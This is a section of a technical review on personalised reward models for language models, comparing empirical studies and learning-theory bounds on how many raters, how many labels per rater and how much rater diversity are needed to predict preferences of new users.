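Two studies of text ratings examine the number of labels per rater, and their results appear to conflict. In *Corpus Considerations for Annotator Modeling and Scaling*, Sarumi, Neuendorf and colleagues (2024) trained models on many subsets of seven datasets and measured the improvement over a model that ignores who the rater is. In subsets with at most 18 raters, the improvement correlated more strongly with labels per rater (0.42) than with the number of raters (0.16). On most datasets, it levelled off after a couple of hundred labels per rater. In subsets with more than 18 raters, neither correlation was significant.

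In *Who Do Perspectivist Models Predict Well?*, Lowmanstone, Sivakumar and colleagues (2026) ran 15 algorithms on 46 datasets and compared raters within each dataset. The algorithms were not significantly worse at predicting raters who had supplied fewer labels. The conflict with Sarumi and colleagues may be due to a difference in method. Sarumi and colleagues gave every rater more labels at once, which also enlarged the training set, whereas Lowmanstone and colleagues compared raters who all benefited from the same shared data. If so, having few labels from one rater does little harm to predictions for that rater as long as others supply plenty, which would support collecting a few labels from each of many raters. But both studies tested only raters who were in the training data, so they can't show how well the models predict new users.

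Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *Instant Personalized Large Language Model Adaptation via Hypernetwork*, tested new users, and their results count against simply recruiting more people. Their method turns a profile of a user's past activity into a small set of extra parameters for a language model, which then classifies or writes text for that user. Increasing the number of training users from 20% to 100% of those available made little difference, but drawing them from 50 clusters of similar profiles instead of 10 helped. With this change, the F1 score, a measure of accuracy that runs from 0 to 1, rose from about 0.508 to 0.560 on classification tasks with test users chosen to be unlike the training users.

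Adding clusters may also have added users, but that probably doesn't explain the effect, because results stayed flat when only the number of users increased. The finding is compatible with the polling argument if a fifth of the users already covered most of the available clusters, since more users drawn at random would then mostly come from clusters already covered. It suggests that a developer who can choose raters should look for people unlike those already recruited. The tasks did not involve reward models, so the size of the effect may be different for them.

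A small number of raters does not always produce a poor model, either. According to *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025), fewer than 20 trained annotators supplied the human labels for the ready-made reward model that Xu and colleagues tested on Chatbot Arena. The model did almost as well on new users as Cai and colleagues' personalised method. AI-assisted curation added far more training data than the annotators could label, so the model did not depend on their choices alone. Still, a few people can be enough to teach a model the preferences that nearly everyone shares.

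None of these studies tests the advice directly. A direct test would train personalised reward models on a fixed number of choices made by real people, vary only how many people made them, and evaluate the models on new users.

### What a population average leaves out

The guarantee assumes that raters are drawn independently from the user distribution. Ten thousand volunteers from one website are a sample of that website's users, and recruiting more of them gives a more precise estimate for the wrong population. The guarantee also assumes that the distribution stays the same after training. If people later ask different questions or develop different tastes, the bound no longer applies to their loss. Capping the loss is a milder assumption, but it means that a mistake can't count for more than the cap, however confident it was.

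Even when all this holds, the bound concerns an average over people. In the population split 70 to 30, a pooled model trained on enough raters would estimate almost exactly that 70% prefer long summaries, and it would do better than chance on average. But the loss for each person in the minority would still be 1.20, far worse than guessing, and adding raters would not reduce it. The variation between people, which the bound treats as a source of error (B) that more raters average away, is the reason the model fails for the minority.

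Lowmanstone and colleagues found a pattern like this in real ratings. The algorithms were less accurate for raters who often disagreed with others about the same texts, even though those raters had all contributed training data. A new user with unusual tastes has contributed none, so the model needs a way to combine what it learned from other people with the few choices this user makes.

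## The view that people differ along a few shared dimensions

A model can learn a new user's preferences from fewer choices if tastes vary along a small number of dimensions, d, that everyone shares. It then only has to learn d weights for the new user, one per dimension, because it has already learned the dimensions from the raters in the training data.

The polling argument works only if there are raters whose tastes match the new user's. On the shared-dimensions view, a new user can combine the features in a way that no rater does. The raters only have to differ enough from one another for training to find the features, a condition called user diversity.

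### Setting a new user's weights

Suppose training has produced two features, detail and warmth, and Clara, a new user, compares eight pairs of responses. In four pairs, the responses are equally warm but one scores a point higher on detail, and she picks the more detailed one three times. In the other four, the responses are equally detailed but one scores a point higher on warmth, and she picks the warmer one once.

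Adaptation fits the two weights that make these choices most likely. A weight w gives the higher-scoring response a probability of 1 / (1 + e^−w). This probability matches three choices out of four when w is ln 3, so Clara's weight for detail is about 1.10. Her weight for warmth is about −1.10.

Clara then gets two answers to a new prompt. A scores 2 higher than B on detail and 1 higher on warmth, so the difference in reward is 1.10 × 2 − 1.10 × 1 = 1.10, and the model predicts a 75% chance that she will choose A. She has never compared answers that differ in both detail and warmth, so the prediction relies on the assumption that a point of detail is worth the same to her in every comparison.

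The features can depend on the prompt, so the model can make detail count for less in a joke than in a recipe, but it makes the same adjustment for every user. If Clara wants detailed recipes and short jokes while Ben wants the opposite, the model needs separate features for detail in recipes and detail in jokes.

If Clara had picked the more detailed response all four times, a larger weight would always fit her choices better, so no finite weight would be best. In *Language Model Personalization via Reward Factorization*, Shenfeld and colleagues avoid this by penalising large weights. Their method, PReF, otherwise adapts to new users with the same logistic regression as Barreto and colleagues' reward-feature model.

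### Learning the features

Training is harder than adaptation because the features are unknown too. The model multiplies unknown weights by unknown features, so the problem is no longer convex and the result can depend on the random starting values. Many solutions also give the same predictions. For example, Ana's weights of 0.5 for detail and 0.2 for warmth are equivalent to weights of 0.35 for "detail plus warmth" and 0.15 for "detail minus warmth". We therefore can't infer a person's values from the individual weights.

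Shenfeld and colleagues make training more stable by choosing better starting values. They arrange the choices in a table with a row for each rater and a column for each comparison. They then use singular value decomposition, a standard technique, to approximate the table by giving each rater d weights and each comparison d feature differences. Training refines these numbers. Without these starting values, accuracy varied much more between runs, especially for new users. Few datasets include several people's choices on the same comparison, so most of the training labels come from language models simulating users.

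The number of features, d, must also be chosen carefully. With too few, the model can't represent how people differ. With as many features as raters, it can give each rater their own feature, with a weight of 1 on that feature and 0 on the rest. Barreto and colleagues warn that the model may then become a separate reward model for each rater. Its features would describe individual raters rather than what they share, and a new user would need as many weights as there are raters.

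Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, found severe overfitting on real choices. They trained LoRe, the model of Bose and colleagues, on 200 people from Community Alignment, a preference dataset collected in five countries. LoRe predicted 99.5% of the training choices but only 61% of new choices by the same people. The ready-made reward model it builds on scored 64% without this training. With a single feature, LoRe did almost as well as the ready-made model, but it fell further behind as features were added.

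The researchers' own method, RBD, scored 67% with the same data and numbers of features. They attribute the difference to RBD's penalties on large weights, so a high d does less harm when the model is constrained in another way.

### Which people each model can represent

The reward-feature model and PReF allow any weights, positive or negative. LoRe requires non-negative weights that add up to one, so with a single feature it gives everyone the same reward. Eldagla and colleagues demonstrated this on simulated users with opposing tastes. With one feature, LoRe's accuracy was 51%, while RBD, which allows negative weights, reached 89%. LoRe needed a second feature to match RBD.

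PAL, Chen and colleagues' method, similarly restricts how it mixes its K typical users, or prototypes. In PAL-A, each prototype is an ideal point in a space of responses, and a response gets a higher reward the closer it is to the person's point. In PAL-B, each prototype maps the prompt to a direction, and the reward measures how well a response lines up with it. Bose and colleagues point out that PAL-B is a special case of a model with shared reward features. Before a new user gives any labels, PAL can use the average of the raters.

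The mixing weights must be non-negative and add up to one, which confines new users to the convex hull of the prototypes, the region between them. Suppose PAL-B has two prototypes, one with Ana's weights for detail and warmth (0.5 and 0.2) and one with Ben's (−0.3 and 0.2). Every mixture of the two has a weight of 0.2 for warmth, so if a new user dislikes warmth, no number of labels can correct the model. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that PAL does not generalise to people outside the convex hull.

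Unrestricted weights would solve the problem in this example. Adding −0.375 times Ana's reward to −0.625 times Ben's gives the reward of someone who dislikes warmth and doesn't care about detail. However, the restriction prevents a few misleading labels from pushing the estimate of a new user's reward far from the rewards of everyone the model has learned about.

*CoPL* (Choi, Cho and colleagues, 2025) uses the preferences of similar people more directly. It builds a graph that links each rater to the responses they chose and those they rejected. Training repeatedly updates each rater's embedding from those of the linked responses, and each response's embedding from those of its raters. Information can therefore pass between two raters who have no comparison in common, through a third who shares one with each. A language model then scores new responses using the rater's embedding.

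For a new user, CoPL finds raters who chose some of the same responses and averages their embeddings, giving more weight to raters whose predicted preferences fit the new user's labels. This requires no fitting, but the new user has to judge responses that are already in the graph. Because an average always lies between the raters' embeddings, CoPL has much the same limit as PAL.

Choi and colleagues tested CoPL on 10,000 simulated users in four groups, with each group caring about a different one of UltraFeedback's four scores. With 16 labels from each new user, CoPL was 61.6% accurate, compared with 55.7% for a pooled model. Fitting a new user's embedding to the labels, instead of averaging the embeddings of similar users, gave 59.2%. But each new user had exactly the same priorities as about 2,500 raters, which favours a method that looks for similar people.

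### Tests with constructed users

Barreto and colleagues ran the most thorough tests of shared features, using constructed users. These users like or dislike 13 properties, which range from simple ones, such as sentence length and the share of vowels, to the share of words that are synonyms of words in the prompt. The model had no access to these 13 scores and had to learn its own features from the raters' choices.

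In the standard setting there were 60 raters and 500 new users, and each person had a 70% chance of liking any given property. At most about one new user in twenty would share all 13 tastes with any of the raters, so simply finding a matching rater would rarely work. A pooled model predicted 62.6% of the new users' choices. The reward-feature model with 32 features did as follows:

| Labels per new user (k) | Accuracy |
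|---|---|
| 1 | 54.8% |
| 3 | 57.5% |
| 5 | 58.9% |
| 10 | 70.5% |
| 30 | 76.6% |
| 50 | 77.7% |
| 90 | 79.0% |

Ten labels per user were enough for the personalised model to clearly outperform the pooled model, but with five or fewer it did worse. The jump between five and ten labels is out of line with the rest of the curve, so the exact number needed to beat the pooled model is uncertain.

Results also depended on how much people's tastes varied. The pooled model did better when people were more alike, and did worst when each property had a 50% chance of being liked, which makes tastes as varied as possible. The reward-feature model's performance barely dropped in that case, as long as it had at least 32 features. In another experiment, raters and new users came from populations with different shares of likes. Both models did worse, but the pooled model's performance dropped much more.

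Surprisingly, the model needed 32 features when only 13 properties determined every choice, possibly because the learned features only approximate those properties. A model with 128 features also adapted well to new users, even though it had more than enough features to give each rater a separate one. All of its features came from the same language model, which may have helped to keep them general.

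Barreto and colleagues also used the model to choose among up to 40 responses to each prompt. After 30 labels from a new user, its choice matched that user's tastes better than the pooled model's choice more often than it matched them worse. This advantage grew with the number of responses.

These users suit the method unusually well because their tastes have the form it assumes and they never contradict themselves. The experiments show that a model can discover shared dimensions and use them for people with new combinations of tastes, but they can't show that real people's tastes have this form.

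### Making better use of the first few labels

Results with up to five labels are poor because adaptation sets the weights from those labels alone, and many combinations of 13 likes and dislikes fit five choices equally well. A penalty on large weights helps only partly, because it pulls the weights towards zero, where the predicted probability is 50% for every choice.

RBD instead pulls each person's weights towards those of the typical person, by writing them as a shared part plus a personal deviation and penalising large deviations. With no labels from Clara, the model predicts what people generally choose, and it departs from that only as far as her choices justify. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) uses the same division for image generation, where users may also supply only a few comparisons. A further step is to learn the starting point for adaptation.

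In *Uncertainty-Aware Variational Reward Factorization via Probabilistic Preference Bases for LLM Personalization*, Lee, Kweon and colleagues (2026) object that LoRe and PReF estimate a single set of weights for each user, even when there is little evidence for it. Their method represents a user as a probability distribution, which narrows as labels accumulate. It compares this distribution with a set of shared preference styles, also represented as distributions, and gives more weight to the closest styles. They report better accuracy than LoRe, PReF and PAL on PersonalLLM, Reddit TL;DR and PRISM, for both seen and new users.

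Another approach is to ask better questions. PReF chooses each comparison to reduce the uncertainty about the user's weights. Write Δ for the list of feature differences between two responses. The uncertainty about a comparison is proportional to

√(Δᵀ H⁻¹ Δ), where H = Σ p(1 − p) ΔΔᵀ + βI.

The sum runs over the questions already answered, p is the predicted probability for each, β is the strength of the penalty on large weights, and I is the identity matrix. H is therefore large in directions that earlier questions have covered.

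Suppose Clara has answered only her four questions about detail, the model predicts 75% for each, and β = 0.25. The entry of H for detail is 4 × 0.75 × 0.25 + 0.25 = 1, and the entry for warmth is 0.25. A one-point difference has an uncertainty of 1 for detail and 2 for warmth, so the next question should be about warmth. In tests with simulated users, Shenfeld and colleagues found that 15 questions chosen this way were as useful as more than 40 random ones. They also found little benefit from using more than six features when each user gave 40 labels.

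### Why training must tell raters apart

A simpler method is to train an ordinary pooled model and fit only its final layer to each new user. Barreto and colleagues tried this with ten labels per user. Accuracy was 62.9%, almost the same as the 62.6% the pooled model achieved without adaptation, while the reward-feature model reached 70.5%.

Features learned from pooled choices can fail to capture how people differ. Suppose half of the raters like warmth and the other half dislike it equally strongly. Warmth then doesn't help to predict the average choice, so pooled training doesn't favour learning a feature for it. If a new user strongly likes warmth, the model may have no feature that it could weight more heavily to adapt to them. If the model can tell the raters apart during training, warmth helps to predict each rater's choices, so training favours learning it.

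The comparison is not quite fair, though, because the pooled model has to fit 1,024 final-layer weights for each new user, compared with 32 in the reward-feature model. Ten labels are too few to estimate 1,024 weights well, which may explain part of the difference. Flexibility did reduce accuracy in a related test, where adaptation also retrained a small neural network. The best accuracy there was 55.4% with ten labels and 57.1% with 100.

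Barreto and colleagues also included ten of a new user's choices in prompts to Gemini 1.5 Pro and GPT-4o, two leading language models of 2024. Both models' accuracy stayed close to 50%. The researchers suspect that the models ignored the examples and used their own judgement, which has little to do with vowels or adverbs. They then defined a user who always prefers the response GPT-4 scored as more helpful. The examples again made little difference, as Gemini's accuracy was 63.4% without them and 62.0% with ten.

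The prompt may have contributed to this, because its instructions to act as an impartial judge and be as objective as possible are poor advice for predicting one person's taste. Both models are also far behind those of 2026, so the result is weak evidence of what prompting can achieve now.

### Reward models in the role of users

Barreto and colleagues also used existing reward models as simulated users, so that the tastes being tested were not ones they had defined themselves. They used eight reward models for UltraFeedback and ten for PersonalLLM. In each round, they trained on the choices of all but one and adapted to the remaining one with 50 labels. The reward-feature model matched or beat the pooled model in most cases, but its advantage was smaller and less consistent than with the constructed users.

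One reason is that reward models trained on pooled choices largely agree. The researchers even removed comparisons on which two or fewer models disagreed with the majority. They expect a greater advantage with real individuals, whose differences would not have been averaged out. That is plausible, but individuals are also less consistent than reward models.

### Evidence from real people

Bose and colleagues published accuracies for LoRe on simulated users from PersonalLLM and on the real choices in Reddit TL;DR and PRISM:

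| Data | Pooled, seen users | Pooled, new users | LoRe, seen users | LoRe, new users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PersonalLLM, very diverse | 86.3% | 86.4% | 94.3% | 93.3% |
| PersonalLLM, moderately diverse | 87.8% | 87.2% | 94.6% | 93.6% |
| PersonalLLM, nearly uniform | 93.2% | 93.1% | 96.0% | 96.1% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 100 labels per rater | 60.0% | 60.0% | 65.0% | 66.2% |
| Reddit TL;DR, 150 labels per rater | 63.2% | 64.3% | 66.2% | 66.7% |
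| PRISM | 64.0% | 61.0% | 71.0% | 71.0% |

As expected, LoRe's lead on new users in PersonalLLM shrinks from 6.9 points to 3.0 as users become more alike. PersonalLLM's simulated users are mixtures of the kind LoRe assumes. The PRISM result is harder to believe. LoRe gained ten points on new users who had supplied fewer than four labels on average, whereas PAL scored 70.8% on seen users but only 59.0% on new ones.

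Eldagla and colleagues could not reproduce accuracies this high. They report, citing private correspondence with Bose and colleagues, that a bug in the released preprocessing code had affected the published numbers. LoRe's results in the table are therefore not reliable evidence that shared dimensions help with new users.

Shenfeld and colleagues tested PReF on 28 volunteers. Each volunteer made 15 choices, which PReF used to set that person's weights. Each then compared 15 personalised answers with GPT-4o's standard ones. The volunteers preferred the personalised answers 67% of the time (95% confidence interval 57% to 77%). The features came entirely from simulated users, so they carried over to real people to some extent. But the study doesn't show that each volunteer needed their own weights, since most people may like the same changes. Giving some volunteers answers based on another person's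 weights would have tested this.

Eldagla and colleagues made that kind of comparison with existing data and found no benefit from personal weights. On both PRISM and Community Alignment, a person's own weights predicted their choices no better than the weights of another person picked at random. They also adapted RBD to 60 new users with between 5 and 50 labels each. Adaptation never beat giving everyone the shared weights, and with five labels it was 1.2 points worse. The shared weights did beat the ready-made reward model by 2.9 points on these users.

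The method can detect personal differences that are strong enough. When the researchers planted artificial preferences in the PRISM data, accuracy rose from 54% to 83% with the same number of labels per person. However, they planted these preferences in the embeddings the method relies on, which came from a reward model that scores each response the same way for everyone and were not updated during training. The reward model's pooled training may already have discarded information about some of the ways real people differ, as Barreto and colleagues' experiment with the final layer suggests. The result is therefore strong evidence against adding personal weights to a frozen pooled model, but weaker evidence against learning shared features from scratch using data that identifies each rater.

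## What can be proved about shared dimensions

The experiments do not establish how many raters and labels a model needs before its features work for a new user. Theorists have studied a general version of this question since the 1990s. Baxter (1995), in *Learning Internal Representations*, considered a learner that faces many related tasks, such as recognising different handwritten characters. Each task comes from a probability distribution, which he calls the environment, and has its own examples. If we treat each user as a task and each label as an example, the environment is the user distribution, and the data arise in the way Barreto and colleagues describe for preferences.

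### How many raters the features need

Baxter divides the model into a representation, which all tasks share, and a small output function for each task. In a reward-feature model, these are the features and the user weights. His first theorem gives the number of labels per rater that makes seen-user loss close to training loss:

- O(a + b) if the model learns each rater's preferences separately
- O(a + b/N) if N raters share a representation

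The O means the formula leaves out constant factors. The quantity a measures how many different output functions the model can express, and b measures how many different representations it can express. Each is proportional to the logarithm of a covering number, as in Barreto and colleagues' Proposition 2. For neural networks whose output cannot change too abruptly, this logarithm is roughly proportional to the number of parameters. So a corresponds to the user weights and b to the shared parameters, and the data needed to learn the shared parameters is split among the raters.

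Take a model that starts from an embedding of 768 numbers and computes five features, each a weighted sum of those numbers. It has 768 × 5 = 3,840 shared parameters and five weights per user. Ignoring the constants, the requirement is:

| Raters (N) | Labels per rater, a + b/N | Labels in total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3,845 | 3,845 |
| 10 | 389 | 3,890 |
| 100 | 43 | 4,340 |
| 1,000 | 9 | 8,840 |

Learning 1,000 people's preferences separately would take about 3.8 million labels.

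A new user is a harder case. Baxter's second theorem requires about b raters before the representation reliably serves a new task, which then needs only O(a) labels of its own. In the example, that is about 3,840 raters with about six labels each. A hundred raters with more labels each would not be enough, because extra labels per rater do not reduce the number of raters required. A system trained only to recognise the digit 1, for instance, could learn a representation with a single output, "this is a 1" or "this is not a 1". That representation would be perfect for its one task but useless for recognising a 7, however many images of the digit 1 the system had seen.

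For a model with two billion shared parameters, the same rule would require about two billion raters. Baxter expects real learners to need far fewer tasks than his bound, which covers the worst possible environment. In his small experiment, networks learned functions of a ring of ten pixels with one to four adjacent pixels lit. Each function depended only on how many pixels were lit. There were 14 such functions, and a representation learned from one of them worked well for the others.

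### Why labels from raters do less for a new user

The second theorem evaluates a representation using the best possible output function for the new task, but in practice we have to learn that function. *The Benefit of Multitask Representation Learning* (Maurer, Pontil and Romera-Paredes, 2015) bounds the loss when the output function is learned from the new task's n labels. Its method also removes logarithmic factors from the rates and works for inputs of any dimension, including infinite.

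They prove separate results for raters and new users. Both concern excess loss, the amount by which the model's loss exceeds the lowest loss that a model of this form could achieve. Leaving out constants and a term for the risk of an unlucky sample, the typical rates are:

- 1/√(Nn) + 1/√n for the raters
- 1/√N + 1/√n for a new user

In each line, the left-hand term comes from learning the features and the right-hand term from learning one person's weights. Every label helps to learn the features for the raters, but only the number of raters matters for a new user.

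Maurer and colleagues explain the difference with an extreme case in which each task always produces the same example. More examples from the same task then add no information, so N tasks are equivalent to N examples, whatever n is. Real raters are less repetitive, but their labels still come from only N people, which makes the missing n another instance of the participation gap.

For features that are weighted sums of a D-dimensional embedding, with inputs spread evenly over a sphere, the new-user bound becomes roughly

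d√(D/N) + √(d/n).

The number of raters therefore has to be well above d²D, which is 19,200 for five features and 768 dimensions. Above that, only the √(d/n) term matters. Learning each person's preferences separately gives a bound of √(D/n), so sharing reduces the labels each person needs by a factor of about D/d, or 154 here. If the embedding has hardly more dimensions than there are features, Maurer and colleagues conclude that sharing isn't worth the extra computation.

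Proving that sharing is better requires a lower bound on the error of separate learning, because the upper bound might be loose. The lower bound used here applies to a noiseless yes-or-no task and to any method that does not depend on the choice of coordinate axes. With 768 dimensions and 50 labels, such a method almost always gets at least 29% of cases wrong if it learns each task alone. The upper bound for shared features is above 50% at these sizes, even with unlimited raters, so the two bounds do not prove an advantage here. They do so only when n is far above d and D is far above n.

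### The guarantee for PAL

Chen and colleagues adapted this theory to preference data. Their Theorem 2 covers new users of PAL-A, which gives each person an ideal point made from d prototypes. It makes these assumptions:

- The raters and the new user come independently from one user distribution.
- Each rater gives n labels, and the new user gives the same number, so k = n.
- The model applies a linear map to the embeddings, which already include the prompt. It then measures distances to the ideal point.
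- The two responses in each comparison are independent draws from a uniform distribution over the surface of a sphere in D dimensions.
- There are fewer prototypes than raters and fewer than D, and the entries of the matrices to be learned have a fixed size limit.
- The loss lies between 0 and 1 and is Lipschitz, which means that a small change in the predicted difference in reward can change the loss only in proportion.
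- Training finds the parameters with the lowest possible training loss.

With high probability, the excess new-user loss is then at most about

√((D² + Dd²)/N) + √(d/n),

ignoring constants and logarithms. The part with N, the rater term, is the price of having few raters. The part with n, the feedback term, is the price of having little feedback.

The theorem compares PAL with the best model of the same form, one that uses everyone's ideal weights. It does not assume that people's tastes fit that form. If a new user lies outside the convex hull of the prototypes, that model may serve them badly too, and the guarantee can still hold.

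With D = 768 and d = 5, the two terms are:

| Raters (N) | Rater term | Labels (n) | Feedback term |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 24.7 | 10 | 0.71 |
| 1 million | 0.78 | 50 | 0.32 |
| 61 million | 0.10 | 500 | 0.10 |

The loss cannot exceed 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for any preference dataset in use. Including the theorem's constant of 18 would raise the number of raters required from 61 million to about 20 billion, more than twice the world's population. Most of this requirement comes from the D² term, which is needed to learn a completely general notion of distance between responses. With the Dd² term alone, as in the bound for linear features, 1.9 million raters would be enough to bring the bound down to 0.1, again ignoring constants.

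The theorem thus shows how the error scales, but not how large it is. PAL needed far smaller numbers than these on the artificial Reddit preferences, where its better version predicted new users' choices well after training on ten workers. In Chen and colleagues' simulations, 40 labels were enough to make predictions for new users about as accurate as those for users seen in training, though the simulated users never contradicted themselves and always fitted the model.

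The scaling shows that more labels per rater tighten the bound for seen users much more than the bound for new users. The matching theorem for seen users gives a bound of √((D² + Dd + dN)/(Nn)). With 1,000 raters and 100 labels each, this is 2.4, while the bound for a new user is 24.9. Neither number guarantees anything, but ten times as many labels per rater would cut the seen-user bound by about two thirds and barely change the new-user bound.

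### One label per rater, or several

The feedback term seems to contradict the advice to collect one label each from as many raters as possible. With n = 1 and five prototypes, the term is 2.2, and adding raters does not reduce it.

The advice applies to estimating the average loss of a model fixed in advance, which is a different problem. It also suits a pooled model, which has no user weights to learn.

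A personalised model has to learn how people differ, and one label per rater contains no information about that. Suppose two populations compare a warm response with a detailed one. In the first, half the people always choose the warm response and half always choose the detailed one. In the second, everybody picks at random. If each rater makes one choice, both populations produce an even split, no matter how many raters take part. Two choices per rater make the populations easy to tell apart, because people with firm tastes choose the same kind of response both times, while people who pick at random do so half the time.

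Two labels may still be too few to learn several features. If nothing restricts a rater's d weights, the model can usually fit any d choices by that rater perfectly, whatever the features are, so those choices cannot show that the features are wrong. Raters in Bose and colleagues' division of PRISM have so few labels that a model with five features and unrestricted weights could fit a typical rater's choices without learning anything that applies to others. Restrictions such as PAL's non-negative weights, or a penalty on large weights, reduce this problem because the model can no longer fit every choice.

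A sensible plan is therefore to collect enough labels from each rater to test the features, preferably more than d, and to spend the rest of the budget on more raters. Chen and colleagues' theorem sets k equal to n, but new users will usually give fewer labels than paid raters.

### When the raters are too alike

Many raters with many labels can still leave a feature unlearned. Suppose the true features are detail and warmth, and half of the raters have weights (1, 1) while the other half have (2, 2). Everyone likes both features equally, and some people simply feel more strongly. Their rewards are

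detail + warmth and 2 × (detail + warmth),

so the data can only reveal the sum. We could add any number to the detail score of a response and subtract it from the warmth score without changing a single prediction. A model might, for instance, learn two identical features, each equal to half of the sum. Its training loss would be as low as possible, and so would its seen-user loss.

Suppose a new user has weights (1, −1), meaning they like detail and dislike warmth. Response A scores one point higher than B on detail and one point lower on warmth. The user's reward is 2 higher for A than for B, which gives an 88% chance of choosing A. But detail and warmth add up to the same total for A and B, so the model predicts 50% whatever weights we give it. Its expected loss on this comparison is 0.69, compared with 0.37 for a model with the right features. Neither more feedback from the new user nor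 more labels from the same kinds of rater would reduce this loss.

User diversity is the condition that rules this out. To check it, write each rater's weights as a column w, multiply it by itself to get the matrix wwᵀ, and average over the raters. With semicolons between rows, the example gives

G = ½ × [1, 1; 1, 1] + ½ × [4, 4; 4, 4] = [2.5, 2.5; 2.5, 2.5].

For any unit vector u, uᵀGu is the squared change in reward when the features move one unit along u, averaged over raters. The eigenvalues of G are the values of uᵀGu along its principal directions. Here they are 5 along (1, 1) and 0 along (1, −1). The zero eigenvalue means no rater's choices depend on the difference between detail and warmth.

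If the raters were split equally among the other two kinds and a third kind with weights (1, −1), the eigenvalues would be 3.33 and 0.67, and the data would identify both features. A third kind with weights (1, 0.9) would also be enough in principle, but the smaller eigenvalue would be only 0.0014, and a finite dataset would contain effectively no information about the difference between the features. Diversity is therefore a matter of degree, and raters who differ only in the strength of their preferences do not provide it.

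Baxter's pixel experiment shows why the failure can be milder in practice. The representation learned from one function gave almost the same output for one lit pixel as for two, presumably because that function did not need to distinguish them. A new output function could still distinguish them by using large weights to magnify the small difference. But this test gave the new function a correct label for every possible input. With only a few inconsistent human choices, a model could not reliably set such large weights, and a penalty on large weights would prevent it.

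### Average guarantees and individual ones

Baxter, Maurer et al. and Chen et al. do not assume diversity. They do not need to, because their guarantees are averages over new users from the same distribution as the raters.

Suppose 1% of the population has weights (1, −1). There is a 37% chance that a group of 100 raters includes none of these people, and then the model cannot learn what sets them apart. On comparisons like the one above, it does no better than a coin toss for them, and their loss is about 0.32 higher than under a model with the right features. The average loss over all new users rises by only 0.003, so a guarantee on the average can easily still hold.

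If such people made up 30% of the population, the average would be much worse, but a random group of 100 raters would almost certainly include some of them. Assuming that raters and new users are drawn from the same population therefore takes the place of requiring diverse raters. This assumption is the weak point of these results, because new users may come from a different population.

### Is diversity necessary?

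Kang (2026), in *Personalized Alignment Revisited*, asks exactly when a personalised system can learn efficiently. In each round of Kang's model, a randomly chosen user submits a prompt, the system offers some responses, and the user picks one. The system then refits its features and every user's weights. Its regret for the round is the reward of the response this user would like best minus the reward of the response the system ranks first.

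Regret is bounded if its expected total stays below a fixed limit, however many rounds there are. In Kang's analysis, the alternative is that regret grows without limit, at least as fast as the logarithm of the number of rounds.

Kang's condition is weaker than requiring every eigenvalue of G to be positive. Users' weights only have to cover the directions in which a change to the features could alter somebody's best response. If responses were always as warm as they were detailed, for example, nobody would need to tell the two features apart. Kang states that this decision-relevant diversity is necessary and sufficient for bounded regret. A simple method that always refits to all the data achieves bounded regret under this condition, but every method in a broad class has at least logarithmic regret when it fails. Correspondingly, for a fixed dataset, the number of labels needed to reach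 an expected regret of ε grows only with log(1/ε).

The results assume a finite set of users who all keep giving feedback. The users' true rewards must be weighted sums of features that the model can represent, and the parameters must vary continuously within fixed limits. Each user's best response must also beat every other response by at least a fixed margin. Two equally good paraphrases would violate this margin condition, which Kang defends as a convention for ignoring differences too small to notice.

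Two of Kang's theorems together undermine the claim of necessity. One uses the conditions alone to show that any model with positive regret must also have a measurably higher loss. The other, in the appendix, shows that this property is equivalent to decision-relevant diversity. Together they imply that diversity holds whenever the conditions do, so the logarithmic lower bound describes a case that cannot occur.

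The example with weights (1, 1) and (2, 2) shows why. The matrix G has a zero eigenvalue, but the system can still learn to give both kinds of user their favourite response because it only needs the sum of the features. People who supply plenty of their own data do not need other users to be diverse. A person with weights (1, −1) does, but is outside Kang's finite set. The theorems include no weights for that person and put no limit on their regret.

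The simulations have the same limitation. They follow ten users with ten weights each for 400,000 rounds and add no new users. In one run, the last mistake came in round 102,781, after roughly 10,000 choices per user. In another, mistakes continued until round 379,720.

### A proof for one particular new user

*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) does use diversity to prove a guarantee for a user outside the training data. Its method trains and adapts in the same way as a reward-feature model, with n labels from the new user. The guarantee concerns the reward the new user gets from the resulting language model, compared with the reward from a better one.

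Park and colleagues make four assumptions. First, the true rewards are weighted sums of d features that the model can represent. Second, the smallest eigenvalue of G is at least a constant divided by d, so raters' weights cover all directions fairly evenly. Third, any two sets of features that predict such raters equally well are the same up to a rotation. Fourth, there are enough comparisons for their statistics to reflect the whole distribution of prompts and responses. For linear features, this takes on the order of D comparisons.

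For linear features, their bound for a new user is roughly

√(d²D/(Nn) + d²/n),

again without constants and logarithms. The cost of learning the features is √(d²D/(Nn)). In Maurer and colleagues' bound it was √(d²D/N), without the n. Under the stronger assumptions, extra labels from existing raters do help a new user. There is one correct set of features to find, and diverse raters reveal all of it, so it no longer matters whether they are a representative sample of the population. The new user may have any combination of weights up to a certain size, including one that no rater has. This is the formal version of the claim that people with new combinations of tastes can benefit from shared dimensions.

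The omitted constants are large, though, and grow exponentially with the range of rewards. For rewards between −2 and 2, they multiply the term for learning a new user's weights by about 3,000 before we take the square root. Like PAL's theorem, this one is informative only about scaling.

Park and colleagues also prove a lower bound for raters. In the worst case, no method can guarantee an error smaller than a constant times √(d/n). A better proof therefore could not eliminate the feedback term in the other bounds. A person whose tastes have d independent dimensions must supply labels in proportion to d, unless the system knows something else about that person.

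All of these results assume that people share a small set of features. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *A Shared Low-Rank Adaptation Approach to Personalized RLHF*, relax this assumption. They start from an existing reward model and adjust its internal weight matrices for each person. The adjustment for person i is the product BWᵢ, where everyone shares B and each person has their own Wᵢ. Because the adjustment is inside the network, rewards need not be weighted sums of common features.

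The guarantee here is that, for the N people in the training data, the resulting language models come close to the best possible reward, up to a bias that depends on how diverse those people's preferences are. In Park and colleagues' analysis, diversity reveals the features, but here it leaves an error because very different people may not fit a common B. On Reddit TL;DR, Liu and colleagues report 74.65% accuracy with Llama 3 8B, compared with 73.25% for the best previous method. Extending the method to a new user would mean fitting a matrix Wᵢ, which usually has far more entries than the handful of weights in a reward-feature model.

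### What each assumption buys

| Assumption | What it makes possible | What goes wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Raters and new users come from one distribution | An average guarantee for new users, with no diversity condition | Tastes that are rare among raters may be common among new users |
| Everyone's reward is a weighted sum of the same d features | A new user needs only d weights | Some error remains however many labels the new user gives |
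| Raters' weights cover every direction evenly | A guarantee for one particular new user, who may differ from every rater | The model can have the lowest possible training loss and still predict 50% for a user with weights (1, −1) |
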